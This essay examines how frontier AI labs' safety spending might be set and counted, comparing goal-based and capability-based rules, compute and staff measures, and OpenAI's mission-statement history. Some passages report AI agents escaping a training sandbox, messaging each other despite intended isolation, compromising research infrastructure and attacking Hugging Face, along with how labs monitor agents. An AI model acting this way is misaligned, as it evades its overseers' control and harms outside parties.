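# Should an AI lab's safety investment follow its stated goals or its measured capabilities?

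## Two ways to decide how much safety work a lab should do

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Each devotes some computing power, staff and time to making its systems less likely to cause serious harm. The amount can depend on the lab's stated goals, meaning what it publicly says it exists to do or intends to build, or on its models' capability trajectory, meaning how capable they are and how fast that is changing. A lab with modest goals and strong models would have a small safety program under the first approach and a large one under the second.

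*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Because a fixed operation count becomes outdated as training runs grow, the law requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions.

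Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

Compute is the computing power that labs use to train, run and experiment with models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a lab's compute among three uses that compete for the same chips: serving customers, capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods) and safety research. As a baseline, Gan assumes that capability research gets 50 percent, customers 45 percent and safety 5 percent. The safety share is safety compute as a fraction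 of all the compute a lab uses for AI research and development, which excludes serving customers. In Gan's baseline it is about 9 percent. Anthropic estimated its own safety share at about 6 percent for one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Safety investment includes chips, but much of it is alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, says the problems still open include misbehavior in response to hostile inputs, dishonesty, and cheating at training tasks to earn high scores. Some safety work consists of monitoring models already in use. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026 and found that its live monitoring system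 had blocked about 0.002 percent of them, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Labs can also give up development time for safety. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

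Several parties can tie the amount of safety work to a lab's stated goals or measured capabilities. Managers have the most direct control because they allocate the chips. A board can make a budget or a release conditional on safety work, and investors can reward or punish the resulting delay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year because of safety work, which he said a private company could do better. Outside funders, such as foundations and public research agencies, have no say over a lab's chips, but they decide how many independent researchers to pay and when to start.

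Governments can impose the strongest requirements. California already requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. This ties safeguards to capability, though the companies choose the thresholds and the law sets no amount of safety spending. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes much stronger measures, starting with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models. Governments could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for users.

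### Goals, pledges and abilities

People arguing about safety spending often conflate what a lab says it wants to build, what it promises to spend, and what its models can do. OpenAI provides an example of each. Altman and Brockman state the company's goals in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of November 30, 2026. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also argue for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Neither goal includes a quantity, and anyone who wanted to derive a safety budget from the post would first have to decide which goal to prioritize.

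In 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. This was a pledge, meaning a public promise of a specific amount of safety work or a specific safeguard. The abilities of OpenAI's models are separate from both documents, because testers would find the same abilities if the company had published neither.

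The anchor of a commitment is the statement or measurement that determines its size. A lab might anchor its commitment to a goal, by pledging a fifth of its compute to safety because it is building superintelligence, or to a capability, by pledging to add staff each time its models pass a certain test. Some proposals use neither. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, an amount that depends only on the size of the budget.

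### Two invented labs

Two hypothetical labs each have 100 units of research compute. Lab A calls itself a product company. It sells office software and never mentions superintelligence, but its models are improving fast. Lab B has announced that it will build superintelligence, but its models are far behind Lab A's.

A convenient way to compare the models is by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Over the year, Lab A's models go from 8 hours to 32, and Lab B's go from 1 hour to 2.

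Now invent two rules. Under the goal rule, a lab that says it is building superintelligence must have a safety share of 20 percent, and any other lab 2 percent. Under the capability rule, the share is 5 percent at a time horizon of one hour and rises by 3 percentage points with each doubling. For a horizon of H hours:

share = 5 + 3 × log₂(H)

An 8-hour horizon is three doublings above one hour, so Lab A's required safety work at the start of the year is 5 + 9 = 14 units.

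| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab says it is | a product company | a builder of superintelligence |
| Time horizon, start and end of year | 8 hours, 32 hours | 1 hour, 2 hours |
| Safety compute under the goal rule | 2 units, 2 units | 20 units, 20 units |
| Safety compute under the capability rule | 14 units, 20 units | 5 units, 8 units |

At the start of the year the two rules produce similar totals, 22 units and 19. They put them in opposite places.

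The goal rule fails most obviously for Lab A. Its models can do far more good or harm than Lab B's, yet it has to do almost no safety work because its stated goals don't mention superintelligence. The rule also penalizes candor, since Lab B can reduce its required safety work by 18 units by rewriting its mission statement, without changing its plans or models. If regulators adopted such a rule, many frontier labs would probably start describing themselves as product companies.

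It's less clear that the goal rule is wrong for Lab B. Twenty units is a lot to spend on the safety of models that can manage an hour's work. But suppose Lab B raises a great deal of money, buys ten times as many chips, and goes from 2 hours to 16 within a few months. Under the capability rule, its safety share would have to jump from 8 percent to 17, and the lab would be hiring safety researchers just when its models were changing fastest. Under the goal rule, it would have had a full-sized team all along. Lab B's announcement was boastful, but it did indicate where the company was heading.

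The capability rule also has problems, even with Lab A. If Lab A keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders who test only the public one will set the share too low. And since a higher score requires more safety spending, the lab has a reason to make its models score badly. Still, pretending that its models are weak is harder to keep up than a modest mission statement, because customers pay for capable models.

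### Lead time

Safety research takes months or years to produce results. A lab that sets its safety investment only by what its models can do today will therefore start the work late, even if every measurement is correct.

Suppose a safety project takes twelve months from the first experiment to a working safeguard. Lab A's time horizon doubles every six months, so a safeguard designed for models that can handle 8-hour tasks will be ready when the lab's models can handle 32-hour tasks. More generally, if a project takes L months and the time horizon doubles every D months, the models will be able to handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long by the time the project finishes.

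One fix is to set today's share by how capable the models will be when today's research finishes. Under the invented rule, this adds 3 × L/D percentage points. Lab A's share rises by 6 points, so it starts the year at 20 units instead of 14. Lab B's share rises by 3 points because its horizon takes a full year to double. This difference is the reason to use a trajectory as the anchor and not just a level of capability. The drawback is that the amount now depends on a forecast, which could be badly off. Lab B's sudden purchase of chips would have made this forecast wrong unless the forecaster knew about the order. A stated goal is also a kind of forecast, made by the people who know the lab's plans best but also have the most reason to exaggerate them or play them down.

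The twelve months above is only an illustration, because how long the research takes is uncertain. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* expects that solving alignment will take repeated rounds of experiments rather than a single clever idea, and that AI will help but won't be a "magic bullet". It also argues against waiting for AI to solve alignment, because people will keep using models in higher-stakes settings in the meantime.

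In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. These are one executive's judgments, not measurements, but if they are even roughly right, a lab that funds the research only after detecting the dangerous capability in tests would start too late.

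Gan's model gives a reason for labs to do as much safety work as possible, as early as possible. In the model, research builds up a stock of safety knowledge that lowers the danger at every later date, so knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. But Amodei gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. He thinks that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because people could not have learned much about the risks of strong models from the weak ones available then. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

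I think these two positions conflict less than they seem to.

Gan's timeline starts when AI can already automate coding and runs for 18 months at full speed, so "early" there means early in that final stretch, years after 2023. Amodei argues against a slowdown in 2023. He doesn't object to safety research in that year, and he says Anthropic has always spent a substantial fraction of its efforts on it. His comparison is still a reason against building a large program entirely around weak models, which is what Lab B would do under the goal rule. It is unclear how much of what researchers learn from one generation of models still holds for the next.

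Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post from the evaluation group METR, that in late 2026 public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Faster progress means a shorter D. If time horizons doubled every four months, for example, a twelve-month safety project would end with models' time horizons eight times as long as when it began.

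Several labs now propose slowing capability growth as well as adding safety work, which would lengthen D in the arithmetic above. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and by that evening Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly endorsed the idea. Berkowitz noted at the time that they had yet to agree on what "slow" means. Under OpenAI's November 30 proposal, labs would agree on shared capability limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be.

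## How a lab's safety work is counted

The invented rules for Lab A and Lab B each specified an amount of safety compute, but the amount a lab already uses can't simply be looked up. People count safety work in compute, staff or money. These counts can give very different impressions of the same lab, and all three depend on someone deciding which work is safety work.

### Compute

Compute is the easiest of the three to measure precisely, because chips are expensive physical objects and software can log what runs on each one. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and therefore a possible means of slowing that research.

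*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a lab could count all its compute. The lab records each job in a database with its GPU-hours (hours of running time on one AI chip), chip type and dates. For a research job, it also records the job's owner, code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents the job launched. The lab then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and sorts the jobs by purpose, partly with AI and partly by hand. Finally, it estimates how much of its compute sat idle.

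Converting chip counts to computing power can change safety's measured share. Suppose a lab gives its safety researchers 10 of its 100 research chips, and those 10 are older and half as fast as the rest. Safety gets 10 percent of the chips but only 5/95, or about 5.3 percent, of the computing power.

Even a perfect log of compute would miss much of a lab's safety work. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behavior uses almost no compute, and a manager who delays a release uses almost none either. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training frontier models, so safety research's share of compute can't measure the whole effort.

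### Anthropic's week in July

The 6 percent estimate of Anthropic's safety share is for the week of July 13 to July 20. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the estimate, covers how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its compute goes. Anthropic published it on September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

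Anthropic described this as a conservative estimate, IT之家 reports. It did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research. It also left out a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, models that check for misuse. Both choices lower the figure, so 6 percent should be read as a minimum if Anthropic sorted the rest of its work correctly. So far, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account of that. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organizations monitor these numbers, with access to data and systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

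Press reports differ on what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as the share of compute for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI largely carries out, that goes to safety. EconoTimes reports it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven research.

The first reading would mean that AI-driven research at Anthropic devotes twice as large a share of its compute to safety as the company's research overall. AI-driven research would then use at most half of the research compute, because 12 percent of anything larger would exceed the 6 percent total for safety. The second would show how much compute AI-driven research uses, but not how much of that is for safety. IT之家's account appeared within a day of the disclosure and gives more detail about what Anthropic included, which is a modest reason to prefer it.

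According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed two ways to use compute figures: reserving some compute for safety work, and limiting the share available to AI research agents. The 12 percent figure is relevant to the first under IT之家's reading and to the second under EconoTimes' reading, so the difference would matter to anyone writing a rule.

A single week is also a small sample, because a lab's use of compute changes when a large training run starts or when a new model needs testing before release. If a lab devotes 6 percent of its research compute to safety in most weeks, but 20 percent during the six weeks a year when it tests new models, its average for the year is 7.6 percent. A one-week sample would give either 6 or 20 percent.

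Anthropic also chose the week. There is no particular reason to think it chose a flattering one, but a rule that set a lab's budget could not leave that choice to the lab. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that covers the whole period since the last one. The lab could then not leave out any weeks, and readers could see whether the share was rising or falling.

The July figure is more useful as a baseline. It dates from two months before Amodei's call, and Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if labs coordinate a slowdown. A second measurement made the same way would show whether Anthropic had moved any compute.

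### The other labs

No figure comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent has been established for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge concerned future compute and doesn't show how much the company later used.

Outsiders do have estimates of the total compute these labs use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains its method for estimating how much compute each of the four, along with Anthropic, uses for research and development and for inference (running trained models). The estimates cover the compute that labs use, which can differ greatly from what they own because some rent most of their capacity from cloud companies.

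A budget rule needs an actual amount of safety compute, which is the lab's research compute multiplied by the share used for safety. Outside estimates can help with the research compute, but the safety share has to come from inside the lab, since an outsider who knows how many chips a lab is running still can't tell which experiments are safety work.

A share published by another lab might not be comparable with Anthropic's, because a lab that included safety classifiers and mixed-purpose work would report a higher figure for the same activities. According to IT之家, Anthropic calls its measurements a prototype and says that comparisons between labs still need a common method and independent verification.

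### Staff

Outsiders can try to count a lab's safety staff without seeing its computing logs. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, uses what she calls "a rough estimate" of how AI companies staff their work to conclude that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large passenger jet seats roughly 250 to 400 people.

Comparing safety headcounts gives a sense of scale but is too imprecise for setting a budget. Unless a lab shares its staff list, outsiders have to rely on job titles, public profiles and guesswork. There is also no obvious rule for counting people who spend only part of their time on safety. Suppose a lab has 40 full-time safety researchers and 200 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. The lab has 40 safety staff by job title, 60 by working time, and 240 if everyone who contributes counts.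 Including security engineers and policy staff could raise the total further.

Automation is making headcounts less informative. Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. To estimate this share, Anthropic had Claude study how the company carried out its research tasks, using about 15,000 examples from work records, and had a separate Claude model rate how automated the tasks were.

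After Anthropic's AI agents act, a second monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. A headcount of safety staff would include those reviewers but miss nearly all of the work that precedes their review.

Dropping headcounts altogether would still be a mistake, because they capture the reading, arguing and planning that use hardly any compute. They also give some indication of how many people inside a lab are in a position to notice a problem and object to a release, which measures of compute don't show.

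### Money

Money is the only one of the three units that can combine chips and salaries in a single total. Bengio and colleagues also used it when they called for a minimum share of research budgets for safety. But companies' accounts have no standard line for safety, so a lab would have to decide which chips and people to include before reporting a figure.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether safety work is counted in compute or in people. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was estimated at nearly $10 billion. If 68 percent of that went to research, a figure borrowed from an invented example by Dean and Larsen, and safety took 6 percent of the research portion all quarter, Anthropic's safety compute would have cost about $400 million. If Olson's plane carried 300 safety specialists, each costing $1 million a year, the whole industry's specialists would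 cost $75 million a quarter.

All of these inputs are uncertain, but the gap is so large that even sizable errors wouldn't close it. Olson writes that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. On these numbers she is right about roles, since $75 million is less than 1 percent of what a single lab spent on compute in the quarter. Spending on safety compute is several times larger than spending on roles. A safety budget in dollars would therefore mostly measure spending on chips, and a lab could double its safety staff with little effect on the total.

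Price changes also make safety spending harder to compare over time. If the cost of renting chips fell by half, a lab could run twice as many experiments without spending more on safety. If labs bid up the salaries of the same few hundred researchers, spending would rise without any extra research. For comparisons over several years, compute measured in a common unit is a better guide than dollars to the amount of work.

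### Where safety ends and capability research begins

Whatever the unit, someone has to decide which projects count as safety work. The most careful attempt to separate safety from capability research is in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* by Westover and Sheffield (2026). They want to restrict the compute that labs spend on making models more capable, through legislation or voluntary commitments, so they first had to define capability research.

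They set three criteria for a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should remain true even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, passes all three tests. They prefer a narrower one for two reasons. It leaves labs with compute to improve safety, and it lets people outside the labs keep using the models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capabilities total. They are not firmly attached to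 either exemption, and suggest that removing one or both could help if the definition proves too hard to apply.

In doubtful cases, people who want to slow AI progress would rather count harmless work as capabilities research (a false positive) than let capabilities research pass as something else (a false negative). Suppose a lab may use no more than 20 units of compute on capabilities. If 5 units of harmless work count toward the limit by mistake, the lab has only 15 left for real capabilities research, and progress slows more than planned. If 5 units of capabilities research pass as safety work, the lab actually uses 25 units on capabilities, a quarter more than the limit allows. The second error is clearly worse if the aim is to slow progress, and a lab has a reason to encourage it.

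Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work, mainly because of spillover, the extent to which safety work also makes models more capable. For example, a model trained not to cheat on programming tasks learns to write working code instead of code that merely passes the tests. This makes it more trustworthy, but also a better programmer and a more valuable product, so even the most detailed computing log would not show whether the training was a safety project.

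Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the same work helps safety. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult to write, but don't think the exact wording matters much as long as labs can't use the exempt category for work that makes models much more capable. Anthropic's July estimate was similarly strict and left mixed work out of the safety total.

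The definition of safety work can affect a lab's safety share more than any decision about chips. A lab with 100 units of research compute might use 6 for pure safety research and 14 for work that improves both safety and capabilities. Its safety share is 6 percent under a strict definition that counts only the pure safety research, and 20 percent under a generous one that counts both. If a regulator required 20 percent and accepted the generous definition, the lab could comply by relabeling 14 units of work it was already doing.

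That is a good reason to be strict, but strictness causes a problem when the rule sets a minimum for safety instead of a limit on capabilities. A lab would get no credit for making its main model more honest if the same training made the model more useful, but it would get full credit for a side project that never affected a product. Managers under pressure to meet the minimum would have a reason to favor the side project.

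A good deal of valuable alignment research may be of the mixed kind. In a May 2026 post, Daniel Tan guesses that labs have an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that they can never publish, because it is too close to commercial secrets about how they train their models. He suggests this might explain why an Anthropic post about shaping Claude's motivations gave so little detail. If he's right, a strict count would miss this research, and outsiders could not correct for that by reading the lab's papers.

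Westover and Sheffield's definition is also less suitable for counting safety work because they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for a limit on capability research, because a mistake about a tiny project barely affects the total. But safety research often uses little compute, so many small projects could matter a great deal yet add almost nothing to the total.

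A lab could avoid some of these problems by reporting mixed work separately. The lab in the example would report 6 units of safety research, 14 of mixed work and 80 of capability research, and readers could decide how much of the 14 to count as safety research. To check the labels, Dean and Larsen also want each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the exempt category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A lab that had labeled a major training experiment as safety would run a real risk of having to describe it publicly.

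### A percentage of what?

Even when people agree on what counts as safety work, its percentage share depends on the total they divide by. Dean and Larsen break down the compute of a hypothetical lab. Capability research takes 64 percent and serving customers takes 19 percent. Another 2 percent serves customers but also contributes to training, for instance when the lab trains new models on the resulting conversations. Classifiers that check for misuse take 4 percent, research with minimal effects on capabilities takes 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle.

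Suppose that all the research with minimal effects on capabilities is safety research. (This is generous, since some of it could be product development.) With 100 units of compute in total, the lab could truthfully report any of these figures:

| What counts as safety | What it is divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research: 4 units | All research: 68 units | 5.9% |
| Safety research: 4 units | All compute in use: 93 units | 4.3% |
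| Safety research: 4 units | All compute: 100 units | 4.0% |
| Safety research and classifiers: 8 units | All research and classifiers: 72 units | 11.1% |
| Safety research and classifiers: 8 units | All compute: 100 units | 8.0% |

Every row describes the same lab, but the highest figure is nearly three times the lowest. A company that wanted to look good would choose the fourth row, and a critic would choose the third. The first row uses the same definition of safety share as Anthropic's 6 percent figure.

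The choice of denominator also affects how a slowdown would look. In a second illustrative breakdown, for a lab that is pacing itself, Dean and Larsen cut capability research from 66 to 20 percent of compute and raise serving customers to 51 percent. The 66 percent here includes the 2 percent from customer use that feeds back into training. If safety research stays at 4 of every 100 units of compute, its share of all compute doesn't change, but its share of research compute rises from 5.7 percent (4/70) to 16.7 percent (4/24).

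Whether this lab has become safer depends on why the safety share matters. If the worry is that safety research can't keep up with capabilities, the rise to 16.7 percent is a real improvement, because the models are changing more slowly while safety research continues at the same pace. But if making advanced AI safe takes a fixed amount of work, the lab is doing that work no faster than before and has only gained time to finish it.

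When a lab grows, its safety share and the amount of safety computing it does can change differently. If its research compute quadruples in a year and its safety share stays at 6 percent, it does four times as much safety computing. If the safety team keeps the same chips, its share falls to 1.5 percent. OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured by 2023, so later growth would not change the denominator, but the promised amount would not grow with the company either.

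For a rule about research priorities, research compute is a better denominator than all compute, because dividing by all compute would make a lab look less careful whenever its products became more popular. However, labs could shrink research compute by presenting research as serving customers, which is one reason to track customer use that feeds back into training. Misuse classifiers fit better in a separate ratio, with the compute that serves customers as the denominator, since the amount of checking needed grows with the number of users.

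## What labs' stated goals reveal, and how they have changed

The best reason to consider a lab's stated goals when setting its safety budget is that they describe what the lab means to do next. Even a careful count of a lab's safety work covers only what it has already done, and testers can only measure models that exist. When a lab announces that it wants an automated researcher by a certain date, its safety team learns roughly what it will have to make safe and when.

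Goals also influence what a lab builds. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI's targets for automating research had been the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Managers hire people to pursue a goal like that, and researchers pick projects that serve it.

A stated goal can also have legal force, which a benchmark score rarely has. OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in its yearly US tax return. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether the organization is sticking to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according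 to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Staff, journalists and campaigners have no such powers, but they can quote a lab's published goals back to it.

Basing a safety budget on a lab's stated goals would work only if those goals predict what the lab will build and stay the same for long enough to plan around. Labs' goals have met the first condition fairly well and the second much less well.

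### Forecasts by company leaders

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18.

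Some forecasts by other groups were far off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who had predicted success on that scale.

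A forecast by Amodei illustrates the size of the leaders' error. He predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. A little over seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found that this had not happened and estimated that it would more likely take 9 to 15 months in total. If Amodei's best guess was about four and a half months, as Redwood assumes, Redwood's estimate is two to three times as long, which is at the slow end of Todd's range.

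The leaders' success is limited evidence of foresight, because Todd's 18 months were a period of unusually fast progress, when the most bullish group would have done well whatever it knew. Leaders who raise money on their predictions have a reason to be bullish even in years when progress is slow. Other forecasters also did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI checked a survey's median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks and found most of them close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The one clear miss was a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

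Leaders' one advantage is that they control the chips and the staff. When Altman says what OpenAI will build by a certain month, he is partly forecasting and partly telling his staff to build it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was 18 months away. Todd's rule would put the real date anywhere from March 2028 to March 2031, though this stretches the rule, which Todd stated for predictions about the next six months. A twelve-month safety project would have to start by March 2027 to be ready for the early date. This range helps schedule the work, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. If time horizons double every six months, as Lab A's did, they would double six times in those three years, changing the required safety share by 18 percentage points under the invented capability rule.

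### OpenAI's research intern

Altman announced the March 2028 target in October 2025, together with a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. He said OpenAI aimed to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of AI chips and admitted that the company might "totally fail", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

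OpenAI met the September target by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, counts a system as a research intern if it can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labor. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. As the year went on, agents also succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them.

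People still directed much of the work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly notes that the figure of 3.1 workdays shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

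OpenAI's announcement is believable, because an intern who needs help with half of the day-long jobs is still an intern. But the company chose the definition, did the measuring and announced the result. It also gives the intervention figure for tasks of up to a day, while its definition includes tasks of a few days. If a safety budget had depended on the target, OpenAI could have argued either that it had met the target or that it hadn't.

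Even so, the target gave people outside the company a good idea of what was coming. Anyone who took it literally in October 2025 would have correctly planned for agents that could do days of research work within a year, but their preparations might still have come too late. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that by May 12, 2026, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. It also reports that in July, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The message board appeared less than seven months after Altman's announcement, so a twelve-month safety project begun that day would have been little more than half finished.

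More research might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it has acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

OpenAI took its largest safety measures of that summer in response to what its models had done or seemed able to do. In July, it stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards high-scoring outputs) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's target of building an automated intern had been public since the previous October, but the company did not cite that target or its mission as the reason for these measures.

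The target also did not make clear how much OpenAI wanted to hurry. On the holiday weekend of the announcement, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post about the growing dangers of fast progress. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### Nine years of tax returns

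Labs have only recently set goals with target dates, but OpenAI has described its mission to the US tax authority every year since 2016. Willison extracted the mission wording from each filing and compared the versions.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", help the world build safe AI, and openly share plans and capabilities |
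| 2018 | Dropped the promise to share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it itself |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence: its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

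Press accounts of these changes contain some errors. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists six versions, which makes five changes, not six. Gioino also writes that every earlier filing had included the word "safely". Only the filings for 2022 and 2023 did, although every filing before 2024 mentioned "safe AI technology". In 2024 OpenAI removed "safely", which it had used for two years, along with a commitment to safety that was eight years old.

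OpenAI's dropped promise of openness is the easiest change to defend, because the wording and the strategy changed at about the same time and the company gave a reason in advance. In its Charter, a statement of its principles published in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future. It dropped the promise from its filing for that year.

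OpenAI changed its strategy years before it changed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in its filings. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license some of its technology instead (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and was soon selling subscriptions, but its filing for 2023 still included the phrase about financial return.

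For several years, someone who relied on the filings would have misunderstood how OpenAI paid for its chips. By the time OpenAI removed the phrase, investors had already made the need for a return explicit. According to Gioino, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured.

The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission has attracted the most criticism. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, reads the changes as an explicit signal that OpenAI is putting profits ahead of product safety. He also expects that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. OpenAI answers that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and it still discusses safety elsewhere in describing its mission. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General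 Action* (2025), a letter defending its planned restructuring, OpenAI had similarly accused its critics of "serious misconceptions" and insisted that it remained committed to its founding principles.

Ebrahim is right that the wording changed and that investors had gained influence. The filings don't show whether OpenAI spent less on safety. Nobody has established what share of the company's spending went to safety in any of these years, so we can't compare the share before and after the change.

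### The promise to help a rival

The one-sentence mission in OpenAI's 2024 tax filing had been in its Charter since 2018. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The Charter also contains the most demanding safety promise any frontier lab has made. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

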